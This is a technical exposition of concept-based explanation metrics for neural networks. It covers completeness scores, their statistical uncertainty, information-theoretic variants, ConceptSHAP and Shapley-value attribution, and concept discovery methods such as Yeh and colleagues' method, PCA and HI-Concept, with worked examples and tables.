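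A similar issue arises in *GCExplainer* (2021), which explains networks that classify graphs and their nodes. One of its datasets has 600 nodes in two classes and 800 in six others. If the two large classes are equal in size, always guessing one of them is right 21 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for picking one of the eight classes at random. *GCExplainer* reports a completeness of 0.678 and a model accuracy of 0.990 for this dataset, and it treats a completeness near the model's accuracy as a good result. That comparison suits a raw recovered accuracy, but a score rescaled by the formula should be compared with 1. If 0.678 is a raw accuracy, η is 0.64 with a chance level of 12.5 percent and 0.60 with a chance level of 21 percent.

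Setting $a_r$ correctly makes the scores for individual classes harder to interpret. Always guessing the common class gives a chance accuracy of 1 on that class and 0 on the rare one. Suppose the concepts recover 98 percent of the common class and 38 percent of the rare one, which gives the overall recovered accuracy of 0.92. The class scores are then −0.4 for the common class and 7.6 for the rare one. They still average to 0.40 when weighted by class size, but neither means much alone. When classes are unequal in size, the recovered accuracy and the model's accuracy on each class are more informative.

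### How many test inputs a score needs

Even with a fixed decoder and a sound chance level, the recovered accuracy comes from a finite number of inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean. If a measured accuracy comes from $n$ independent inputs, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ it lies within

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

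of the true accuracy. Feng and colleagues use the same inequality to work out how many labeled examples an average concept score requires. For 95 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and 1,000 new test inputs give an $\epsilon$ of 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

To convert this into uncertainty about η, the analyst divides by the model's accuracy minus chance. The table assumes that this difference is exactly known, that the animal and film datasets have equal classes, and that the held-out inputs played no part in the fitting:

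| Case | Test inputs | Half-width in accuracy | Model accuracy minus chance | Half-width in η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal classes | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Animal photographs | 2,965 | 0.025 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Film reviews | 12,500 | 0.012 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 90/10 split, model accuracy 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The film reviews have four times as many test inputs as the animals, but the uncertainty in η is about the same because the gap between chance accuracy and the model's accuracy is smaller in a two-class problem. The score of 0.97 for four film-review concepts would then have an uncertainty range of roughly 0.94 to 1.00. With the 90/10 split, 1,000 inputs give almost no information about η, and reducing the half-width to 0.05 would take about 295,000 inputs.

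The model's accuracy usually comes from a sample as well. If the analyst measures both accuracies of the ten-class model on 1,000 inputs and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each at 97.5 percent confidence, the interval around an η of 0.90 widens to between 0.80 and 1.02. This interval is cautious because the inequality allows for the greatest possible variation in the values, and because the calculation doesn't account for the two predictors often failing on the same inputs. A bootstrap usually gives a narrower interval. The analyst draws 1,000 inputs from the test set with replacement, recomputes the whole ratio, repeats this several thousand times and looks at the spread of the results.

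The inputs also have to be independent. A thousand frames from five videos behave more like five inputs than a thousand, and the 49 patches of one photograph count as one input.

All these intervals are for the trained decoder's score. If that score is measured as 0.85 with a half-width of 0.05, the lower end of 0.80 is also a safe lower limit for η, but the upper end of 0.90 is not an upper limit for η, because a better decoder might score higher.

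### Concepts that don't change the best guess

Accuracy isn't affected by information that leaves the best guess unchanged, like the fence in the horse photograph, however much data is used. Feng and colleagues' formula for a single yes-or-no concept shows exactly when the concept has no effect on the score.

Suppose half the inputs have the concept, and the model says yes on 80 percent of those and on 60 percent of the rest. Counting yes as +1 and no as −1, the average answers are 0.6 and 0.2, and the formula gives

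$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,(0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.70$$

Always guessing yes also matches the model on 70 percent of inputs, so the concept has a completeness of 0. The formula adds the absolute values of the two averages. If both have the same sign, the sum equals the absolute value of the overall average, which a constant guess already achieves. Recovered accuracy therefore rises only if the model's usual answer changes when the concept is present.

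The output of a model that returns yes 70 percent of the time has an uncertainty of 0.881 bits. Knowing whether an input has the concept changes this to 0.722 bits for inputs that have it and 0.971 bits for the others, an average of 0.846 bits. The concept therefore provides about 0.035 bits of information about the output.

Concepts that each score 0 alone can score above 0 together. Suppose a second concept has the same 80 and 60 percent figures, and the four combinations of the two concepts are equally common. Suppose also that the model outputs yes on 85 percent of inputs with both concepts, 75 percent with only one, and 45 percent with neither. The best guess for inputs with neither is now no, which raises the recovered accuracy to 72.5 percent. The pair scores about 0.08, but an analyst who discards every concept that scores 0 alone would discard both.

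### Measuring the missing information in bits

Under the information version of completeness, a set of concepts $C$ is complete if $I(Y;X \mid C)$ is close to zero. This quantity equals $H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$, and an analyst can estimate both entropies by training predictors.

The tool is log loss. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its log loss on an input is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave the correct one. Giving the correct answer a probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs one bit, and one quarter costs two. On average, no predictor that sees only the concept scores can have a log loss below $H(Y \mid C)$, and a predictor that knows the true probabilities reaches it. The analyst therefore takes three steps:

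1. Train one predictor on the concept scores alone.
2. Train another on the concept scores and the full input.
3. Subtract the second one's average log loss from the first one's, using new inputs.

In the running animal example, the best predictor from stripes, hooves and grass has an average loss of half a bit, and a perfect image classifier has a loss of 0. The gap is the half bit that "mane" would supply. Dividing the information in these three concepts by the total gives a score on the usual scale, here 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. In the example with the 80 and 60 percent figures, the target is the model's answer. The concept supplies 0.035 of the answer's 0.881 bits, so the score is 4 percent, while the score based on accuracy is 0.

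The measured gap can be too large or too small because both losses are imperfect estimates. If the concept predictor's loss is 0.05 bits too high and the image predictor's is 0.20 bits too high, a true gap of 0.5 bits is measured as 0.35, and the concepts look more complete than they are. The image predictor is harder to train because it must learn from every pixel. A negative gap is a clear sign that its training has failed.

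The problem goes away if $Y$ is the model's own answer rather than the true label, because the input then determines $Y$. $H(Y \mid X, C)$ is therefore zero, and no second predictor is needed. Apart from sampling error, the concept predictor's average loss on new inputs overestimates the missing information, so it never makes the list of concepts look more complete than it is.

Log loss is more sensitive than accuracy to a few bad cases. A predictor that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 10 bits on that input. Hoeffding's inequality requires bounded values, so the analyst would have to set a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01, the loss can reach 6.6 bits, and 1,000 test inputs give a half-width of 0.29 bits, more than half the gap in the animal example. A bootstrap is usually better here too.

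Other papers on concepts use related estimators, mostly to train models. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces mutual-information terms with cross-entropy, another name for average log loss, and also tries a version that explicitly estimates the information passing from the input to the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a conditional mutual information to limit what a concept's representation can hold beyond the concept. This quantity is zero exactly when the representation has the same distribution given the concept as given the input. The matching condition for completeness is that the answers have the same probabilities given the concept scores as given the whole input.

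*HiMaCon* (2025), a robotics paper, takes a less direct route and splits the conditional mutual information into four ordinary ones:

$$I(X;Y \mid C) = I(X;Y) + I(XY;C) - I(X;C) - I(Y;C)$$

Here $XY$ means the input and the answer taken together. A neural network estimates each term, which adds needless error to a completeness score. The concept scores come from the input, so the answer adds no information about them beyond what the input provides, and $I(XY;C)$ and $I(X;C)$ should cancel. Two separately trained estimates of large quantities won't cancel exactly, and their difference could easily exceed a gap of a fraction of a bit.

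### Information that a given decoder can use

Mutual information assumes an ideal predictor, just as η assumes the best decoder. Usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, makes the choice of predictor part of the definition. The analyst first fixes a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ (not to be confused with the validation set $V$), such as all linear classifiers, or all decoders with 500 hidden units followed by the frozen $h$. The usable information in the concept scores is

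$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid C)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the class can reach with the concept scores, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can reach without them. An empty list scores 0 by construction, so there is no separate chance level to choose. If the class contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

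Suppose the answer is the XOR of two fair coin flips, each coded 0 or 1, and the concepts are the two flips. Together the flips carry one bit of information about the answer, but the linear classifier with the lowest log loss gives even odds on every input, so the information usable by linear classifiers is zero. If we add a third concept, "both flips are 1", a linear classifier can compute the answer by subtracting twice this concept from the sum of the flips. The usable information rises to one bit, although the new concept can be computed from the other two and adds no mutual information.

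With this definition, a low score means that predictors of the chosen kind can't use the concepts, which is closer to what matters if a person has to follow the explanation. A trained predictor still only approximates the best one in its class, so the score still needs to be measured on new test inputs. Two usable-information scores are comparable only if the analysts chose the same class of predictors, so reports should always describe the decoder's design alongside the score.

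## ConceptSHAP: dividing the score among the concepts

A completeness score rates a whole list of concepts, so an analyst who wants to know which concepts matter most has to divide the score among them. If the analyst adds the concepts one at a time and credits each with the increase it brings, the credit depends on the order. In the majority vote of three coin flips, the score rises from 0 to 0.5 with the first flip, stays at 0.5 with the second and reaches 1 with the third. Whichever flip is added second gets no credit, although all three play the same role.

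Yeh and colleagues solve this by averaging each concept's increase over every possible order. This average is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it as a fair way to divide what a group of cooperating players earns. In ConceptSHAP, the players are the concepts and the amount divided is the completeness score. Each coin flip comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

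### Averaging over every order

Suppose the analyst of the animal classifier replaces "grass" with "mane", and treats each concept as a yes-or-no answer. Zebras and horses have manes, while cows and tigers don't. Knowing any one of the three concepts allows 50 percent accuracy, for an η of 1/3. Stripes and hooves together score 2/3, and so do hooves and mane. Stripes and mane identify all four animals and score 1. The increases in each order are:

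| Order of adding | Stripes | Hooves | Mane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, hooves, mane | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Stripes, mane, hooves | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Hooves, stripes, mane | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hooves, mane, stripes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mane, stripes, hooves | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Mane, hooves, stripes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Hooves get a share of 0.22 even though the other two concepts are enough without them. The share measures how much hooves help on average across all the smaller lists, so it doesn't show whether this list needs them.

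For a list $L$ of $m$ concepts, the share of concept $c_i$ is

$$s_i(\eta) = \sum_{S \subseteq L \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every subset $S$ of the list that leaves out $c_i$, and $|S|$ is the number of concepts in it. The bracket is the increase from adding $c_i$ to that subset. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the concepts in $S$ come before $c_i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the concepts before it and $(m-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, out of $m!$ orders. For "hooves", the empty subset has a weight of 1/3, "stripes" and "mane" have 1/6 each, and the pair has 1/3. The weighted increases add up to 1/9 + 1/18 + 1/18 + 0 = 2/9, the same 0.22.

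### The four axioms

Yeh and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it is the only way of assigning shares that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the completeness score of the whole list, so the explanation counts nothing twice and leaves nothing out.
- **Symmetry.** Two concepts that raise the score of every subset by the same amount get equal shares, so names and positions on the list make no difference.
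- **Dummy.** A concept that never changes the score of any subset gets 0. "Grass" would get 0 if every animal in the photographs stood on grass.
- **Additivity.** If an analyst combines two completeness scores into a weighted sum, each concept's share of the combination is the same weighted sum of its two shares.

Efficiency holds only if the empty list scores 0, because in any order the increases add up to the score of the full list minus the score of the empty one. The course notes *SHAP Computation* give the same sum for Shapley values in general. With a badly chosen chance level, like the 0.50 used earlier for classes split 90 to 10, the empty list already scores 0.89, so the shares of a list that scores 0.93 would add up to only 0.04.

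Additivity is the hardest condition to motivate, but it is useful in practice because it connects a concept's overall share to its shares for each class. Yeh and colleagues define the share of concept $i$ for class $j$ as $s_{i,j} = s_i(\eta_j)$, the formula above with the class score in place of the overall one. The overall score is the average of the class scores, weighted by class size, so by additivity a concept's overall share is the same weighted average of its class shares. If a concept has a share of 0.8 for zebras and 0 for nine other equally common animals, its overall share is only 0.08. An analyst who looked only at overall shares might drop the concept that contributes most to the zebra score.

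Class shares can be negative, because class scores can be. If a single concept produced the score of −0.4 for the common class in the earlier 90/10 example, its share for that class would also be −0.4.

For each of their fifty animals, Yeh and colleagues exclude concepts whose closest image patches in that class don't match the concept vector well, then show the three remaining concepts with the largest class shares. Many of the concepts appear under several animals. One that resembles an oval head with large, round, black eyes is important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Others are backgrounds, including a view of sky or ocean and a gray surface that looks like an asphalt road.

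### Concepts that need each other, and copies

In the XOR of $m$ coin flips, the full list scores 1 and every shorter list scores 0. Whichever flip comes last in an order gets the whole increase, and each flip comes last in $1/m$ of the orders, so each has a share of $1/m$, or 0.1 with ten flips. Each flip gets credit although none helps alone, which is an advantage over methods that test concepts individually. But if the analyst drops one of the ten flips, the remaining nine score 0 even though their shares add up to 0.9, so the shares don't predict the effect of dropping a flip.

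Duplicates cause the opposite problem. Suppose concept A recovers 0.6 of the model's accuracy above chance, and the list also contains a copy, A′. Either one alone scores 0.6, and so do both together. Concept B scores 0.3 alone and adds 0.3 to any subset. A comes before A′ in half of the orders and gets 0.6, and in the other half it gets nothing, so its share is 0.3. A′ and B also get 0.3 each, so all three concepts look equally important. If the analyst deletes A′, A's share doubles to 0.6, although the total is still 0.9 and the model has not changed. If the list contained A five times, each copy would get 0.12, and B would look far more important than any of them.

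Discovery algorithms often produce such copies. When Yeh and colleagues compared their method with others on synthetic images, the others missed true shapes partly because they found the same concept more than once. Their own method also produced near-copies on the animal photographs, so they cut the 70 concept vectors to 53 before computing ConceptSHAP. They removed one vector from any pair with an inner product above 0.95 (an angle of less than about 18 degrees).

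They call this step "ad-hoc", and it doesn't remove every kind of duplicate. Two vectors with an inner product of 0.94 both stay on the list and split their credit. So do two vectors that point in quite different directions but represent concepts that always occur together, like stripes on the flank and stripes on the neck. An analyst could instead treat a group of related concepts as one player, adding and removing them together. In the example, the group of A and A′ gets 0.6 however many copies of A it contains.

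Shares alone don't show whether concepts are duplicates or only work together. Three copies of a concept that recovers everything get 1/3 each, and so do the three flips of an XOR. It helps to also report each concept's score alone and the score of the list without it. Both scores are 1 for the copies and 0 for the flips. For 53 concepts, this adds 106 scores, which take little computation compared with estimating the shares.

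### Estimating the shares

A list of 53 concepts has $2^{53}$ subsets, or about $9 \times 10^{15}$. Scoring them all at a thousand per second would take about 285,000 years. Yeh and colleagues instead estimate the shares with KernelSHAP, a regression method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

KernelSHAP looks for shares that come as close as possible to predicting the score of every subset by simple addition. It minimizes

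$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\,\Big[\eta(S) - s_0 - \sum_{i \in S} s_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(k) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{k}\,k\,(m-k)}$$

where $s_0$ is the predicted score of the empty list. The weight is infinite for the empty list and the full one, so the regression has to match both exactly. That forces the shares to add up to the difference between the two scores.

The three animal concepts show why this works. Hooves alone score 1/3, which suggests a share of 1/3. Removing hooves from the full list does not lower the score, which suggests a share of 0. The six subsets other than the empty set and the full list have equal weight, so the regression starts from the average, 1/6. For stripes and for mane, both numbers are 1/3, so each starts from 1/3. These three starting values add up to 5/6, but the shares have to add up to 1. The regression therefore adds 1/18 to each, giving 4/18 for hooves and 7/18 each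 for stripes and mane, which are the averages in the table.

The regression gives exact Shapley values when it includes all subsets, but using only a sample of them saves computation. The most useful subsets to sample are those with very few or nearly all of the concepts, because they give the most direct evidence of what a single concept contributes. These sizes also have the most total weight in the regression. For 53 concepts, the subsets of size 1 together have 13.5 times the total weight of the subsets of size 26, and so do the subsets of size 52.

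Estimating shares from a sample of subsets adds error to the uncertainty already in each score. If the whole list scores about 1, the average share of 53 concepts is only about 0.019. A single completeness score from the 2,965 held-out photographs has a similar uncertainty, 0.01 to 0.02 either way with 95 percent confidence, or 0.03 by the more cautious Hoeffding's inequality used earlier. The error in a share is usually smaller than the uncertainty in a single score, because each increase compares two scores on the same photographs and many errors cancel. Even so, an analyst should repeat the regression with new subsets and resampled photographs before ranking concepts with similar shares.

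### What happens to the concepts left out

To score a subset, the analyst has to decide what the decoder receives in place of the missing concepts. There are two main options:

- **Refitting:** train a new decoder for every subset, using only the concepts in it.
- **Masking:** keep the decoder for the full list and set the scores of the missing concepts to 0.

The definition of η suggests refitting the decoder for each subset of concepts, because it uses the best decoder for whatever list it is given. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues also compare the completeness score to removing concepts and then partly retraining the model. But their paper doesn't say whether they refit the decoder for ConceptSHAP. A reviewer of the paper noticed a related problem in concept discovery, where the best decoder depends on the concept vectors and so would need refitting whenever they change. Yeh and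 colleagues train the vectors and the decoder together, which produces a decoder suited to the full list and not to its subsets.

Other evidence points to masking. Discovering the animal concepts and computing their shares took about three hours on one graphics processor, according to Yeh and colleagues. Refitting the decoder for even 1,000 subsets in that time would have left less than 11 seconds for each refit. The Google Research script for the animal photographs, in the paper's code repository *concept explanations*, builds a single ConceptSHAP model and passes it to the function that computes the shares. It also passes validation data but no training data, which refitting would normally require. However, the script alone doesn't rule out refitting on the validation data, and it uses only 8 concepts, so there would be only 256 subsets to refit.

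The choice can change the shares considerably, as the animal example shows. Masking sets the score for "mane" to 0, but the decoder has learned that 0 means "no mane", not "unknown". The result depends on the rule that the decoder happens to have learned. Suppose one decoder ignores hooves and relies on stripes and mane. Another first checks for stripes. It then uses hooves to tell zebras from tigers and a mane to tell horses from cows. Both identify every animal, so both give the full list a score of 1:

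| Concept | Refitted for each subset | Masked, decoder ignores hooves | Masked, decoder uses all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hooves | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Mane | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Refitting measures how much useful information the concepts contain, while masking measures how much one particular decoder relies on them. Neither shows what the original model uses. If A and A′ are duplicates, masking with a decoder that happens to use only A would give A all of the 0.6, and retraining the decoder from another starting point could give it all to A′ instead. Masking can also produce combinations of scores that were absent from the decoder's training data. The decoder may be less accurate on these than a constant guess, which can make some shares negative.

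A compromise is to train one decoder on inputs with randomly chosen concepts removed, along with a signal marking which ones are missing. The decoder can then learn the best guess for each subset, which approximates refitting it each time but takes only one longer training run.

### The film-review experiment

Yeh and colleagues also computed shares for the four film-review concepts that together score 0.97. The model classifies IMDB reviews as positive or negative. To interpret each concept, they collected the 500 ten-word phrases closest to its vector and counted the words in them. "Worst" appears 168 times in the phrases for concept 1, and "excellent" appears 50 times in those for concept 4.

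They then tested whether the concepts affect the model's predictions. For each concept, they picked five of its 500 phrases at random and appended them to the end of every test review. The average prediction for the original reviews was 0.516, where lower means more negative.

| Concept | Frequent words in its phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction after appending | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
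| 1 | worst, awful, waste, poorly | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | movies, like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The shares add up to 0.901, not 0.97, which contradicts the efficiency axiom. Rounding can explain a gap of at most 0.007, and the paper doesn't mention the discrepancy, so its cause is a matter of conjecture. The shares may have come from a different decoder than the score of 0.97 did. The animal script builds its ConceptSHAP model separately from the model it uses to discover concepts. If the film-review code did the same, a decoder that recovered about 3 percentage points less accuracy would account for the gap. Alternatively, the empty list may have scored about 0.07 instead of 0, or the regression may have given the full list a finite weight,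 so that the shares didn't have to match its score.

The missing 0.069 could change the ranking of the concepts. It is more than twice concept 2's lead of 0.026 over concept 1, so if most of it belonged to concept 1, the order would be reversed.

Appending phrases from concept 1 changed the predictions much more than appending phrases from concept 2, although concept 2 has the larger share. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may contribute more to completeness because it may be better at detecting mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 has trouble explaining. This is plausible, because a share depends on how many reviews a concept helps to classify correctly, while the appending test depends on how strongly its phrases move the prediction. But they didn't test this explanation, and the difference between the two shares may not be real. Concept 4 also has the smallest share but the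 second-largest effect in the appending test.

A reviewer asked for a control that appends five random words, in case the unusual text itself was affecting the predictions. The reviewer later marked this point as addressed by the rebuttal, and the recommendation to accept the paper also called the replies to the reviewers' doubts convincing, but the paper reports no such control. The results are some evidence against the reviewer's concern, since the negative concepts lowered the average prediction and the positive ones raised it. A general effect of adding strange text should move the prediction in the same direction for all four concepts.

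Such an effect could still distort the sizes. If random phrases alone lowered the average to 0.45, the effect of concept 2 would shrink from −0.152 to −0.086, and that of concept 3 would grow from +0.078 to +0.144. A good control would append five random ten-word phrases, because five random words add only a tenth as much text as the test did.

### Shapley values as a measure of importance

Critics object that Shapley values can give credit to something the model does not use. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues describe a model that depends only on whether an animal is black or white. The dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 90 percent of the cats are white and 90 percent of the dogs are black. The chapter uses the example to criticize TCAV, but it also reveals a problem with ConceptSHAP. Suppose the concepts are "white" and "cat", and the target is the model's own answer.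 "White" alone scores 1. "Cat" alone allows 90 percent accuracy, for a score of 0.8. With refitting, "white" receives a share of 0.6 and "cat" receives 0.4, although the model does not use species.

One defense of ConceptSHAP is that it divides up information, and "cat" does contain information about the model's answers. The causal concept effect, which the chapter also covers, instead measures how much the model's average output changes when someone switches a concept on or off in the input. For "cat" it would be 0, because changing the species without changing the color has no effect on the output. The drawback of this measure is that it requires altered inputs, either from an environment where people can make such changes or from a generative model that imitates them.

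The same disagreement exists for Shapley values that explain individual predictions from input features. VVSOR's *shapr* (2025), a set of slides about a software package for computing these values, contrasts two ways to score a subset of features. The conditional version fills in the missing features according to what the known ones imply, so it would treat a cat as probably white and give "cat" some credit. The simpler approximation fills them in independently of the known ones. It would give "cat" no credit, but it may evaluate the model on combinations that never occur in real data. One way to estimate the conditional version is to regress the model's output on the known features, which closely resembles refitting a decoder on a subset of concepts.

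Another objection is that the axioms establish the Shapley value as the only measure with these four properties, but don't establish that an explanation needs all four. Additivity in particular doesn't describe what makes a concept important, though it does make the class shares average out to the overall share. An analyst who doesn't need additivity has less reason to prefer the Shapley value over simpler measures, such as the drop in completeness from removing a concept.

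Ranking concepts by share is also a poor way to choose a short list. Suppose B in the duplicates example recovers 0.25 instead of 0.3. A and A′ still have shares of 0.3, so an analyst who keeps the top two concepts keeps both copies, for a completeness of 0.6. A and B together would reach 0.85. The remedy is to choose the list by its completeness score, for example by repeatedly adding the concept that raises the score most. This greedy method can fail on an XOR, where no concept raises the score until the last one is added. For short lists, the analyst can score every subset instead.

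ConceptSHAP divides up the performance of a stand-in for the model, made up of the decoder and the upper part of the network. Kumar and Ahuja argue that every check of whether a concept explanation matches the model needs such a stand-in to combine the concepts, and that simplifying the stand-in to make it easier to understand makes it less faithful to the model. ConceptSHAP reduces the behavior of a decoder with 500 hidden units to one number per concept. These numbers are easy to read, but an analyst can't reconstruct from them how the decoder combines the concepts.

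## Scoring concepts discovered inside a network

An analyst can use the completeness score to search for concepts as well as to grade a finished list. Clustering methods such as ACE look for patterns that recur in the activations, but a recurring pattern can be unrelated to the model's answers. Yeh and colleagues instead adjust the concept vectors to maximize the score. Researchers who extract features from language models use a measure of the same form, called loss recovered.

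### Completeness as a training objective

Accuracy is a poor training target because it changes in jumps. Turning a concept vector slightly usually leaves every answer the same, so the training algorithm gets no hint about which way to turn it. Yeh and colleagues replace accuracy with the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. They keep the network frozen and train the concept vectors and the decoder $g$ together to maximize the average over the training inputs of

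$$\log h_y\big(g(v_c(x))\big) + R(c)$$

The first part is the log loss with its sign reversed, so increasing it increases the information about the label that the decoder can extract from the concept scores. The second part is a regularizer, a term that rewards other desirable properties of the solution:

$$R(c) = \frac{\lambda_1}{mK}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{p \in T_k} \phi(p)\cdot c_k \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j \neq k} c_j \cdot c_k$$

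$T_k$ contains the $K$ training patches whose activations are closest to concept vector $c_k$. The $\lambda_1$ term rewards similarity between each concept and these patches, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes similarity between different concepts. Yeh and colleagues set $K$ to half the average class size, which would be about 270 for the whole set of animal photographs.

Without the log-probability term, the discovered concepts could be anything that recurs in the patches, such as plain sky, whether or not it helps identify the animal.

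Without the $\lambda_1$ term, the concepts could be complete but unreadable. Suppose the concept scores are plain inner products, and "stripes" and "grass" are replaced with two mixtures, "stripes plus grass" and "stripes minus grass". A decoder can recover the original scores by adding and subtracting the new ones, so both pairs of concepts have the same η. But an analyst looking at the patches closest to a mixture would struggle to name it. The $\lambda_1$ term favors the readable pair by pulling each vector toward a real group of patches.

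Without the $\lambda_2$ term, several vectors could converge on the same group of patches. The term discourages this only weakly when there are many concepts, because it penalizes the average similarity over all pairs. In the animal experiment, $\lambda_2$ was 10 and there were 70 vectors, so making one perpendicular pair identical would lower $R(c)$ by only 10 × 2 / (70 × 69), or about 0.004. Since $\lambda_1$ was also 10, a vector that copied another would raise $R(c)$ if its closest patches became just 0.03 more similar to it on average. This may help explain why Yeh and colleagues had to remove 17 of the 70 vectors afterwards as near-copies.

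### Tests on synthetic shapes and animal photographs

The labels of the synthetic images depend on only five of the fifteen shapes, which gives a known answer to check against. Yeh and colleagues used each of several methods to find five concepts. These included ACE with square patches, ACE with image segments, principal component analysis (PCA), and k-means, which groups similar activations and uses each group's center as a concept vector.

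Twenty graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning then looked at the ten patches closest to each concept and chose the shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two methods, and eight students judged each method.

| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the most common one, out of 5 | Automated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
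| ACE, segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

All eight students who judged the new method found all five relevant shapes, while someone choosing at random would find about 1.5. The alignment score is the accuracy with which the best-matching concept vectors separate images that contain a relevant shape from images that don't. It needs no human judges, and always giving the same answer would score 0.5.

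The students mostly agreed with each other for every method, including those that found the wrong shapes. For k-means, they agreed on 4.75 concepts out of 5, but their answers included only 3.75 of the relevant shapes. People can therefore agree on what a concept shows even when the model doesn't need it. Yeh and colleagues saw the other methods fail in three ways. ACE found the same shape more than once, one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten of its patches, and one k-means concept showed a shape that had no effect on the labels.

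The test favors the new method in two ways. The new method was the only one that trained its concept vectors on the labels, which depend on just the five relevant shapes. The test also set the number of concepts to five, the correct number, which an analyst working with real photographs wouldn't know.

Yeh and colleagues also tried their method on the animal photographs without the log-probability term. This version kept the regularizer, so it still looked for distinct groups of similar patches, but its completeness was much lower than the full method's. The result shows that readable patterns in the activations don't necessarily form a complete set of concepts. However, a method trained to raise a score should beat a version trained without it, and Yeh and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. The student judgments are better evidence that the concepts are good, but the students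 judged only the synthetic shapes.

### When PCA maximizes the score

PCA needs no labels and no training by gradient descent, so it would be a convenient substitute if it found equally complete concepts. Yeh and colleagues prove that it finds the best possible concepts under these conditions:

- The upper part of the network, $h$, preserves distances: if two sets of activations are 3 units apart, so are the outputs.
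- The model gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 on every validation input.
- Each input has only one part, the concept scores are plain inner products, and the decoder is linear.
- The score measures squared error in the output instead of accuracy.

The proof uses the defining property of PCA, which is that the first $m$ principal components let a linear decoder reconstruct the activations with the least squared error of any $m$ directions. Because $h$ preserves distances, the squared error in the output equals the squared error in the activations. The model's output is always exactly the correct label, so this is also the squared error in predicting the label. The first $m$ principal components therefore also predict the labels with the least squared error.

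The first two conditions are nearly impossible to satisfy together. If the model gives every zebra photograph the same output and $h$ preserves distances, all zebra photographs must have identical activations at the chosen layer. Real classifiers map many different activations to the same output, so PCA may use up its components on differences that don't affect the output.

PCA can still score very well when these conditions fail. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, used ten principal components as concepts for each of six text classifiers. Predictions from those components matched the classifier's own on 85 percent of test inputs for one classifier and on more than 96 percent for each of the other five. The classifiers had only two or four classes, and the components came from a layer close to the output, so ten numbers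 could easily carry enough information.

### Recoverable information and information the model uses

Because a decoder can use information that the model ignores, a search for complete concepts may find some that have no effect on the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues compare the problem to ice cream sales and sunburn. Hot weather increases both, so sales predict sunburn, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent sunburn.

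Their method, HI-Concept, adds a term that rewards concepts for affecting the output. It builds on the objective of Yeh and colleagues and makes three changes:

- The decoder learns to match the model's own output instead of the true label.
- A second term rewards the decoder for reproducing the original activations.
- A causality term rewards large changes in the output when a concept's score becomes 0.

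In the notation used here, the training minimizes the causality term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}} = -\sum_{c_i \in S}\,\sum_{x}\,\Big|\,h\big(g(v_c(x)\text{ with } c_i = 0)\big) - h\big(g(v_c(x))\big)\Big|$$

where $S$ is a selection of the concepts. Making this negative sum smaller means making the changes larger. Accurate recovery and large effects are conflicting aims, so Zhao and colleagues switch the causality term on halfway through training. From then on, only the concept vectors change.

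They measure a concept's impact as the average change in output when they remove it. They also report how much the recovered accuracy changes without it. The table gives results for BERT, a language model that they used to sort news articles into four topics:

| Concepts (10 in each set) | Agreement with BERT | Average impact | Average change in agreement per removed concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 99.79% | 0.001 | 0.01 points |
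| Yeh and colleagues' method | 93.46% | 0.025 | 4.44 points |
| HI-Concept without the causality term | 99.92% | 0.029 | 2.95 points |
| HI-Concept | 99.90% | 0.058 | 10.54 points |

The last two rows show most directly that completeness can miss differences in impact. If the four topics are equally common, both sets of concepts have a completeness of about 0.999 when the analyst scores agreement with the model, yet the average impact of one set is twice that of the other. Zhao and colleagues found a similar result when they compared four layers of BERT. Recovery was close to 100 percent at all four, while impact was about 0.150 at the three earlier layers and 0.058 at the last one. They attribute that difference to the earlier layers having a separate concept score for each word or word piece, instead of one for the whole text.

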